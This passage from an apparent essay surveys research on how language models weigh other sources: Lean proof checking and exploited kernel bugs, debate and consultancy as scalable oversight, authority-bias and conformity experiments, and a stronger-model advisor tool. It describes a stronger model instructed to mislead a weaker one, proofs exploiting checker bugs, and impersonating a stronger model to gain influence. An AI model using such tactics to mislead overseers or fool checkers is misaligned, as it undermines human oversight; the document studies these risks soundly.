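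Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to people reviewing a language model's answers. In one of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one requirement at random against fixed records. If the schedule violates only one of 200 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need about 600 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so checking all 200 requirements would be better.

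Freivalds' test is so much more efficient because one wrong entry among a million changes the result for half of all possible choices of r. Most of the difficulty in designing an interactive proof is finding questions that spread a single mistake this widely. Nobody has such questions for most of what one model tells another.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for a verifier who makes mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives the verifier another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a verifier does each check correctly 98 per cent of the time and rejects a claim after any failure, a true claim could pass all 20 checks only about two thirds of the time. The small model should therefore have a program do the arithmetic in Freivalds' test instead of working it out in its own text.

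In this framework, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Asking the larger model to clarify its reasoning has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues studied simulations in which one language model questioned another about graduate-level science and other expert questions. Answers that went unrevised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

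### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, and a computer can check a proof that no human has read. In October 2026, OpenAI published one of its models' refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in computer science relied. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. The problem is to decide whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

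Because Lean has checked the proof, someone who can't follow the argument no longer has to trust OpenAI or its model about the steps, but they still have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a reviewer has to establish that the statement captures ordinary 3-SAT and uses the usual definitions of a machine and of running time. The Lean proof establishes a running time of about 2 to the power n(log log n)²/√(log n), while OpenAI's written paper has log log n without the square. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either result refutes the hypothesis. But Lean checked only the slower time, so a reader who cites the faster one is relying on the paper for the difference.

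Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. He calculated that the algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. A scheduling program that replaced its solver after reading about a "verified subexponential algorithm" would gain nothing.

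If the larger model writes both the proof and the statement, it can prove something useless. A theorem called "the function is safe" might cover only single-threaded runs. An engineer can avoid this by writing the statement first. Lean has a tool called comparator that checks a submitted proof against a statement fixed in advance. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a proof passes only if it proves that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps.

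The list of axioms matters because a proof can bring in new things to trust. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few lines of nonsense as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. Lean had two ways to evaluate one operation on text, and they gave different answers. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The trick needed an optional axiom that treats the results of compiled code as correct, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen that it relied on more than the kernel.

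Kernels have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes one that let a malicious program prove any theorem, even when someone used comparator. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of its discovery. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted proof that exploited the bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

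One defence is to run several kernels written by different people. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single one would catch. This works well against accidents, since two programmers will rarely make the same mistake, but less well against a determined source. Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in another kernel, nanoda, at the same time. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different precautions for honest and possibly malicious attempts. A stronger source is also better at finding holes in the checker, so the small model can't completely ignore whether the source is sincere.

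Still, trusting a checker is much better than trusting the source, because thousands of people use the same checker and look for faults in it, and each repair protects every later proof. For the customer count, though, a proof would have to assume something about the closed library, and the small model would have to trust someone about that assumption.

### Two models argue before a judge

Most claims between models don't come with a formal statement, so the small model has to evaluate arguments. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from watching two experts argue, and AI researchers have turned this into a procedure called debate. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for one answer and the judge may be able to question it. Supporters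 of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, which would give the honest side an advantage.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One statement in each pair was true. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The p-value is the chance of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate made no difference.

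| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Consultancy didn't help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.38 to 76.56 per cent (p = .041), a slightly larger fall than under debate. But the consultant argued for the false statement half the time, far more often than an ordinary adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time would. These figures therefore don't show how listening to such an adviser would affect a judge's accuracy.

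The human result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, but tossing a coin would have raised it to 50 per cent, which is over half of the gain. With roughly 90 judges, the margin of error on the 57.6 per cent is about ten points. Confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy. Among people who read debates, including some who then discussed them in groups, those who were at least 75 per cent confident afterwards were right 74 per cent of the time.

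Differences in starting accuracy may also explain much of the contrast between people and models. If a debate corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of right ones, judges who start at 41 per cent accuracy will rise to about 55, while judges who start at 85 will fall to 81, even though the debate persuades both groups equally well. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 improved from almost the same starting point as Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemma ended up no better than chance. Still, the example suggests that a recipient should be wary of reading arguments for both sides of a question it can already answer fairly well.

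Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Carro and colleagues suggest that it helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the earlier experiments they review mostly fit this. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, got better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

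Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Weighting people's votes by their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers told each copy which general belief to hold and then made the panel agree on an answer. When two of the three held the true belief, discussion lowered accuracy from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of a more varied panel of seven models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but the researchers had also given its members different personalities, so the gain may not come from mixing models.

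### A critic that is free to agree

In that experiment, one debater always had to defend a falsehood, but in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the debaters could take whichever side they believed. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid-pattern puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

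The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
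| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions because the critic pointed to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

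Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's message rather than summarising it. The evidence for the first condition seems stronger. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, so even perfect use of its message would have added little. But the second condition also failed in those two pairs, and with only five pairs in total it's hard to separate the effects of the two conditions.

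On the three successful pairs, the judge also scored within three points of the critic, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as checking it. Checking would matter more if the critic were biased or dishonest, which the experiment didn't test. Checking also helps only if the judge acts on what it finds, and models sometimes find an error and adopt the answer anyway.

Letting the critic choose its side can also make its objections evidence in themselves. If a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong solutions and 10 per cent of right ones, an objection makes the odds that the solution is wrong eight times higher, even if the judge can't follow the argument. A critic told to object will object to every solution, so its objection is no evidence. The judge then has only the argument to go on, and a strong model can argue well for a false answer. This is probably one reason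 why Elasky and colleagues found larger gains than Carro and colleagues did. Another is that a judge can check a program by tracing it through an input, but can't check claims about the history of supersonic flight using only a debate transcript.

### Letting the advisers settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and let both sides change their answers. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differ. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge then reads the transcript and answers the question.

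The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two strong models was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
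| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two strong models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Since one of the two answers was always right, a judge that picked between them at random would score 50 per cent. Debate did no better than that. Jiang and colleagues explain why with a formula that, leaving out small errors by the judge, comes to

judge's accuracy ≈ P(the advisers agree on the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree)

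where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. In a debate the advisers never agree, so the judge's accuracy is simply q, which is close to one half for a judge that can't follow the arguments. Disagreement resolution does better than this whenever the advisers talk each other into the truth more often than into error.

The judge has very little effect on the outcome. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method therefore replaces trust in one adviser with trust in the answer two advisers agree on, which can also be wrong. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer only about 38 per cent of the time, although Claude alone was right 64 per cent of the time. A small model that knew which adviser was better would have done better overall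 by following that adviser. The exception was the pair GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, whose discussions produced better results than either model alone.

The gains over debate were largest for the weakest judges, at 6.3 points on average, while debate did better by about three points for stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues could test this with only one pair of advisers, but the result fits the formula, since a stronger judge has a higher q. They also assume the advisers are honestly looking for the answer. A persuasive adviser with a reason to mislead could convince the other, and the judge would then see only agreement.

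### Asking for the run that fails

For the coding model, these results favour asking a second strong model to challenge the verdict "safe" by looking for an order of steps that breaks the function. The small model can replay any order the critic finds, so the critic doesn't have to be honest or argue well, and a false alarm wastes one run.

If the critic finds nothing, some trust is still necessary. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions are unsafe, and the critic can break 40 of them. Of the 960 functions it can't break, 10 are unsafe, so its failure to find a fault lowers the risk from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a critic that never tried would also report nothing, and the risk would still be 5 per cent. The small model can't tell from the report alone whether the critic tried. An engineer can check by mixing in functions known to fail and seeing how many the critic breaks.

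## How do present models respond to what other sources tell them?

When a critic reports that it found no fault in a function, the small model has to decide how much to trust that report. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, studied such decisions with yes-or-no questions, changing only the supposed source of the advice. They added a sentence to each question saying that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. The researchers made these reports up and picked the answer at random, so it was right about half the time.

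On BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, the four models tested agreed with nine mistaken experts 36.5 per cent of the time and with nine mistaken language models 16.0 per cent of the time. Both figures overstate the influence of the advice, because the four models got 10 to 12 per cent of the questions wrong without any advice, and on a yes-or-no question every wrong answer matches the wrong advice. Nine experts therefore changed about one answer in four, and nine language models only about one in twenty. Friends had roughly as much influence as language models.

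Following a mistaken expert isn't necessarily unreasonable. A model that reads a single question can't know that the researchers invented the experts, and real experts would deserve some weight. Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far the advice moved the probabilities that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave to "yes" and "no". On average, nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds on their answer by about 2,900, and nine mistaken language models by about 40. Under Bayes' rule, it would take fewer than two independent sources, each right 90 per cent of the time, to produce a factor of 40, and between three and four to produce a factor of 2,900. The factor of 40 may not be far wrong for nine real language models, since they would share many of their mistakes.

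In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers to the models being tested. These models rarely changed their answers, but when the human was an expert, 91 per cent of the changes on BoolQ were towards the human's answer, compared with 40 per cent when the human was a friend.

### Ranks, verified sources and peers

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the medical rank of the person suggesting an answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly with no suggestion. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered that by 1.9 percentage points, one from a third-year student by 3.3, one from a chief resident by 9.3 and one from a qualified physician by 35.6. The model was also more confident in its answers after the physician's wrong suggestion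 than with no suggestion. A correct suggestion from the physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points.

The pattern was similar across most of the 11 models, but the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities for the letters A to D, without letting the model work through the problem first. On algebra problems, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 29.5 per cent alone and 48.0 per cent after a high-school student suggested a wrong answer. A wrong answer shouldn't help that much, so the 29.5 per cent probably reflects the answer format as well as the model's ability at algebra. The experiment also can't show how much reasoning would protect a model from wrong suggestions, because even the reasoning models had to answer without it.

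Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a source can mislead models even when its profession isn't given. They had models answer trivia questions in their own words, and added a note giving a wrong answer "according to the verified source", with no evidence that anyone had verified it. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of the answers the model had got right without it. The note didn't mislead the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and the "verified" note the most.

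Most of the models followed this note more often than they followed a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" the same wrong thing. The two notes also differ in confidence, so the gap may not come only from who is speaking. But confidence may matter less than one would think. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told the small model Qwen 2.5 7B false things, such as that grass is purple. It went along with the claim 90 per cent of the time when the text presented it as definite and 14 per cent when the text called it an unverified rumour. But changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the rate by only about one percentage point.

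Kumar and Chopra also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In Qwen 3.5, they found one activation pattern associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Two other models gave similar results. A developer who has trained a model not to flatter its users therefore can't assume that it will resist a bad document or adviser.

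A model can defer to an answer just because it is labelled as a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of one model answer a question, see each other's answers and answer again. Copies are equally good on average, so when two disagree, neither has a general reason to prefer the other's answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen 2.5 32B nevertheless switched to its peer's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own. Removing the labels that showed whose answer was whose cut the margin to 2 points. Such deference achieves very little, because two copies that always adopted each other's answers would swap them and still disagree. A few models kept their own answers more often on some tests, as Mistral 7B did on school mathematics.

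Except for the peers in Choi and colleagues' study, the sources in these experiments gave answers without explanations, whereas a stronger model will usually explain its answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that models adopted the same wrong answer more often when it came with a wrong explanation written for that question. The researchers chose cases where harm seemed likely, so the rates they measured don't show how often this happens in ordinary discussion.

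### How much of its own view does a model keep?

Counting changed answers doesn't separate how strongly a model held its first view from how strongly the report pushed against it. Kawada and Kellis measured the two separately in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which covers twelve open-weight models and more than ten million trials. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. A calculator reports 137. Before showing the report, the researchers recorded how probable the model found each number. Afterwards they recorded the probabilities again and fitted the equation

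log-odds after = w × (log-odds before) + (push from the report)

where the odds compare the reported number with the correct one. Bayes' rule uses the prior odds in full, so w is 1. In the nine models that did the arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model initially gives 127 nine times the probability of 137, and the report should multiply the odds on 137 by 9. A Bayesian would then give the two numbers equal probability. With w at 0.4, the model's prior odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, and it gives 137 a probability of 79 per cent after the report.

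A w below 1 isn't always a mistake. Language models can be overconfident, and an overconfident model should discount its own opinion. If the answers it rates at 90 per cent are right only 70 per cent of the time, a w of about 0.39 corrects for this, and that is well inside the measured range.

The way w changed with the source is much harder to justify. In every model, w was lower when the number came from a tool than from a user. For Gemma 4 E4B, it was 0.60 with a user and zero with a tool, so a tool's report made the model disregard its own estimate completely. The quality of that estimate can't depend on who disagreed with it. A more reliable source should have more influence, but the equation has a separate term for that influence.

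Wording had a similar effect within a user's message. All nine models accepted a wrong number more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". The typical difference was about 18 percentage points. A stronger model could therefore make a weaker one more likely to accept a guess by describing it as the output of a test.

Kawada and Kellis also identified the wrong answer a model gave most often, then measured how much more readily the model accepted that answer than other wrong ones. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most frequent wrong answer 65 per cent of the time when someone else proposed it, but accepted comparable wrong numbers only 6 per cent of the time. A developer who tests a small model with random errors will therefore underestimate the harm from a larger model whose mistakes are similar to the small model's.

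When two different messages supported the same number, the second moved the models less than the first. An exact repeat of the first message moved most of them much less still. Some discount is sensible if the sources might depend on each other, but the models' discount seems to come mostly from the same low w, which shrinks what the model believed before the latest message. As a result, later messages counted for more than earlier ones, which makes no sense for independent reports.

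### When does a wrong answer help?

The same wrong report can raise a model's accuracy on one problem and lower it on another. Kawada and Kellis first estimated how often a model solved each problem alone, then showed it a near miss (a wrong answer close to the right one). The first two columns below give some of their results. The third shows how often a source would have to be right for consulting it to improve the model's accuracy, if the model answered correctly whenever the source did.

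| Model correct alone | Model correct after a near miss | Source must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 15.6% | 0% |
| 76.3% | 22.4% | 69% |
| 100% | 40.8% | 100% |

The third column comes from Kawada and Kellis's formula for the break-even reliability:

r = (G − W) / (R − W)

Here G is the model's accuracy alone, W is its accuracy after a wrong report, and R is its accuracy after a right one. The table sets R at 100 per cent. Even a source that is always wrong in this way is worth consulting on problems the model almost never solves alone, perhaps because a wrong answer close to the right one shows roughly how large the right one is. If the model always solves a problem alone, consulting a source can only lower its accuracy.

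In eight of the nine models, near misses changed from helpful to harmful when the model's accuracy without the source passed a single point, which was between 16 and 47 per cent. So no fixed level of trust in a source was best for every problem. But always consulting the source lost fairly little compared with consulting it only where it helped. If the source was right 80 per cent of the time and a model's accuracy without it was spread evenly over the range studied, the loss was at most 9.5 percentage points. The loss from never consulting it was 18 to 35 points.

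This result compares problems that one model finds hard with problems it finds easy, although it is often summarised as showing that evidence helps weak models and harms strong ones. A more capable model would find more problems easy, so the same evidence should harm it more often. The size of that effect is hard to predict because the point at which evidence went from helping to harming also varied: it was 16 per cent for Qwen3 4B and 47 per cent for the larger Qwen3 32B.

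### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Being able to check an answer should make a model safer, but only if it uses that ability. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models do so on 3-SAT, a problem where a valid setting of the variables is much easier to check than to find. They showed twelve models settings that broke at least one condition and asked for a setting that satisfied them all. Every model returned the invalid setting at least 93 per cent of the time. In separate trials, the researchers asked the models whether the same settings were valid and let them work through the problem before answering. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 per cent of the settings, including Qwen3 32B, which rejected all of them even though it had returned every one as its answer in the other trials.

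This test contained no valid settings, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100 per cent. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that a model can check settings. Better evidence comes from another test, which asked about individual conditions, some satisfied and some not. Eleven models scored between 67 and 100 per cent on it, where guessing would give 50, so most of them had some ability to check, though in a few it was modest.

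The models also did their checking and answering in separate conversations, so they may never have checked the setting they adopted. In similar experiments on physics and molecular biology, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working before answering, although they were allowed 4,096. Gemma 4 31B wrote more. On problems about electrical circuits and reading gene sequences, it adopted 93 per cent of wrong answers when it had to reply briefly. When it had room to work, it adopted 45 per cent in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21 per cent in the third where it wrote most.

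Some models had the relevant information and still didn't use it. A wrong answer to an addition or multiplication often has the wrong last digit, which is easy to spot. Kawada and Kellis could tell from the activations of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B whether a proposed number had the right last digit. When they strengthened that signal, Gemma accepted the number 53 per cent of the time, up from 37, but Llama's answers didn't change.

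Asking the model afterwards whether the number was right doesn't help much either, because its verdict followed its answer. Before answering, Llama called the proposed number correct in 58 of 60 cases. When the researchers altered its activations so that it adopted none of these numbers, it called all 60 incorrect after answering. For the coding model, it would be safer to run the check as a separate step and have ordinary software block the parallel run if the check fails, whatever the model then answers.

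The gap also appears when models must weigh several sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which one person disagreed with three others about a figure such as customer retention. In some versions, the dissenter quoted an impossible statistic, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400 customers, when the correct width was about 3.5. When asked to review that claim alone, every model identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. In the chat, the impossible statistics gave the dissenter about three quarters as much extra influence as valid ones did. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval looked suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55 per cent, close to the dissenter's 49 and far from the others' 82.

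Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for, and concluded that it produced only blanket scepticism, but their figures look better than that. They scored the dissenter's influence from 0, where the model's estimate matches the other sources, to 1, where it matches the dissenter. The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. However, it also made some models less willing to believe valid statistics, and a developer must work out what the flaws might be before writing such a checklist.

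A model can also identify the more reliable source but not use that information when choosing which claim to support. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gives a model claims from two sources that disagree, along with how often each source has been right before. It asks which source has the better record and, separately, which claim the model supports. It then swaps the two records and changes nothing else.

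| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

GPT-5.4 did respond to some evidence. Its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether several reports came from separate observations or from the same one, while GPT-6 Sol's shifted by less than one point. Instructions can change how models respond. When the researchers gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an organised summary of the evidence, adding a written principle for weighing it increased the effect of the swap by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

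Models sometimes check more than they need to. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven recent models 324 scenarios in which they worked with an unreliable partner and could trust it, pay to test it, help it or do without it. The instructions stated how the partner behaved and what everything cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97 per cent of scenarios. The others did so in 57 to 81 per cent, and a common fault was paying for tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that could save only 0.046 on average.

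The difference probably comes from how the task presents the source. Chu and Huang's instructions describe the partner as fallible and list testing as an option, whereas a model asked to solve a logic problem sees a proposed answer with no suggestion that it might be wrong. A developer who measured a small model's caution in one of these settings could easily misjudge it in the other.

### What if the source really is stronger?

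These experiments show that models respond to claims of authority, but not how they would treat a system that really is right more often than they are. Most of the labels given to sources named humans, and "other language models" and "peer" don't imply that the source is any better than the recipient. The researchers also decided how often the labelled source would be right, usually without regard to what the label implied.

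In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) varied the actual gap in ability between models. They grouped two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one stronger model. All three worked on hard mathematics problems, read each other's full answers and then revised their own. Qwen alone was right 58.7 per cent of the time. The table shows gains over a group of three Qwens, and its last column covers runs in which the researchers told the stronger model to defend a wrong answer.

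| Stronger model | Its accuracy alone | Qwen's wrong answers corrected when it was right | Qwen's gain after one exchange | Qwen's right answers lost when it misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.8% | 62.2% | +7.9 points | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.2% | 60.4% | +16.9 points | 6.0% |

Qwen's gain doubled with the stronger adviser, GPT-OSS, because GPT-OSS had more correct answers to give. Qwen was no more likely to accept a correct answer from GPT-OSS than from the weaker adviser. In another test, on questions that require combining several facts, Gemma received advice from Qwen, which was weaker by about 11 points. Gemma corrected itself in 62.5 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and Qwen was right, but it also adopted some of Qwen's mistakes, and its accuracy rose by only about one point.

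The evidence doesn't quite show that these models respond only to the quality of an answer and ignore the strength of its source. The problems that only GPT-OSS could solve were probably harder, so its solutions may have been harder to follow. The models could therefore have trusted GPT-OSS somewhat more and still accepted its solutions at an equal rate. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true difference between the two rates could be ten points in either direction.

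The stronger adviser could also do more damage. After four rounds with GPT-OSS, Qwen was 21.4 points more accurate than in a group of its own copies when GPT-OSS was honest, and 6.2 points less accurate when it was misleading. Some of the difference between the two advisers arises because GPT-OSS almost always kept to its misleading role, while Gemma did so only 69 per cent of the time.

An experiment would have to vary a source's strength and reputation independently to separate their effects. A developer could collect real answers from Gemma and GPT-OSS, tell Qwen which of the two is stronger, and attach the wrong name to half of the answers. If Qwen accepted answers based on the name, a weak or hostile system could gain influence just by claiming to be GPT-OSS. If Qwen relied only on the content, telling it which model was stronger would make no difference, even on questions where it couldn't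 judge the content itself.

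## What happens when a working system consults a stronger adviser?

In most of those experiments, the model hadn't asked for the advice it received. In April 2026, Anthropic released a tool that lets a weaker model ask for help while it works. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheap model, such as Haiku or Sonnet, that does a whole task itself and consults a more expensive one, such as Opus, when it can't settle a decision. The adviser sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the cheaper model continues.

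According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the working model only chooses when to call the adviser. It doesn't have to write a question, because a server sends the adviser the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the files and test results the working model has seen, and whatever it has written so far. The adviser has no tools, so it can't open another file or run a test. It typically returns 400 to 700 tokens of advice, and the server discards the adviser's reasoning.

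A small model that sends its adviser everything has one less reason to distrust the advice, because it hasn't left out any relevant file. But the adviser also reads the small model's reasoning before forming a view, so its approval of the plan is probably weaker evidence than agreement from a model that had worked on the problem separately.

In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on a set of programming problems and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. The two runs also differed in their prompts and in whether Sonnet used extended thinking, so the adviser may not account for the whole difference. With an adviser, Haiku 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose much more, from 19.7 to 41.2 per cent.

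In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, the adviser must rank at least as high as the working model on a single scale of capability. This rules out an adviser that is weaker in general but stronger on the question at hand. A model can still advise another copy of itself, and Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* recommends pairing Opus with Opus for high-stakes tasks that need an independent check. The second copy may well catch a slip, but it is not fully independent because it is likely to share the first copy's misconceptions.

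A developer who wants to keep a record of the adviser's accuracy also needs an adviser whose advice their software can read. Opus 4.8 returns plain text, while the newest Opus returns encrypted advice that only the working model can use.

### Giving advice serious weight

Anthropic suggests a prompt for coding tasks that includes rules for handling the adviser's advice. The working model should give the advice "serious weight", but adapt if a recommended step fails in practice or if primary evidence, such as the contents of a file, contradicts a specific claim. If its evidence supports one course and the adviser recommends another, the working model should call the adviser again, describe the conflict and ask what would settle it, rather than silently switching.

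These rules are closer to Lackey's view of experts as advisers than to preemption, since the working model keeps its own evidence and can act on it. They let the working model trust the adviser without first seeing its track record, as an anti-reductionist would. But that trust has some basis, since Anthropic decides which models can advise which others and has tested some of the pairings.

Lange would also have the working model defer by default, but he bases some exceptions on the adviser's general reliability, such as when it has a history of recurring errors. Anthropic makes exceptions only for particular pieces of advice. If the adviser names the wrong version of a library, Anthropic would have the working model correct the version number. Fricker would also have it become more doubtful about the rest of the advice, which Anthropic doesn't ask it to do.

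The second call resembles Elga's treatment of a guru, because it asks the stronger model to judge what the weaker one's evidence implies. This adviser has already had the evidence, though, so Grundmann's exception for unshared evidence wouldn't apply. Anthropic's reason for calling again is that the adviser may have given the evidence too little weight. But the second answer is useful only if the adviser stands by good advice when challenged, and a model trained to please might abandon it.

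### Is a passing test evidence against the advice?

Anthropic also states in its prompt that "a passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong". According to the prompt, the pass instead shows that the test doesn't check what the advice is about.

Suppose the adviser says a function is unsafe to run in parallel, and advice like this is right 90 per cent of the time. The working model has written a test that has an even chance of catching the fault if it exists. In 100 such cases, the adviser is right in 90, and the test misses the fault and passes in 45 of those. The adviser is wrong in the other ten, and the test passes in all of them. So the test passes in 55 cases, and the adviser is right in 45 of those, or 82 per cent.

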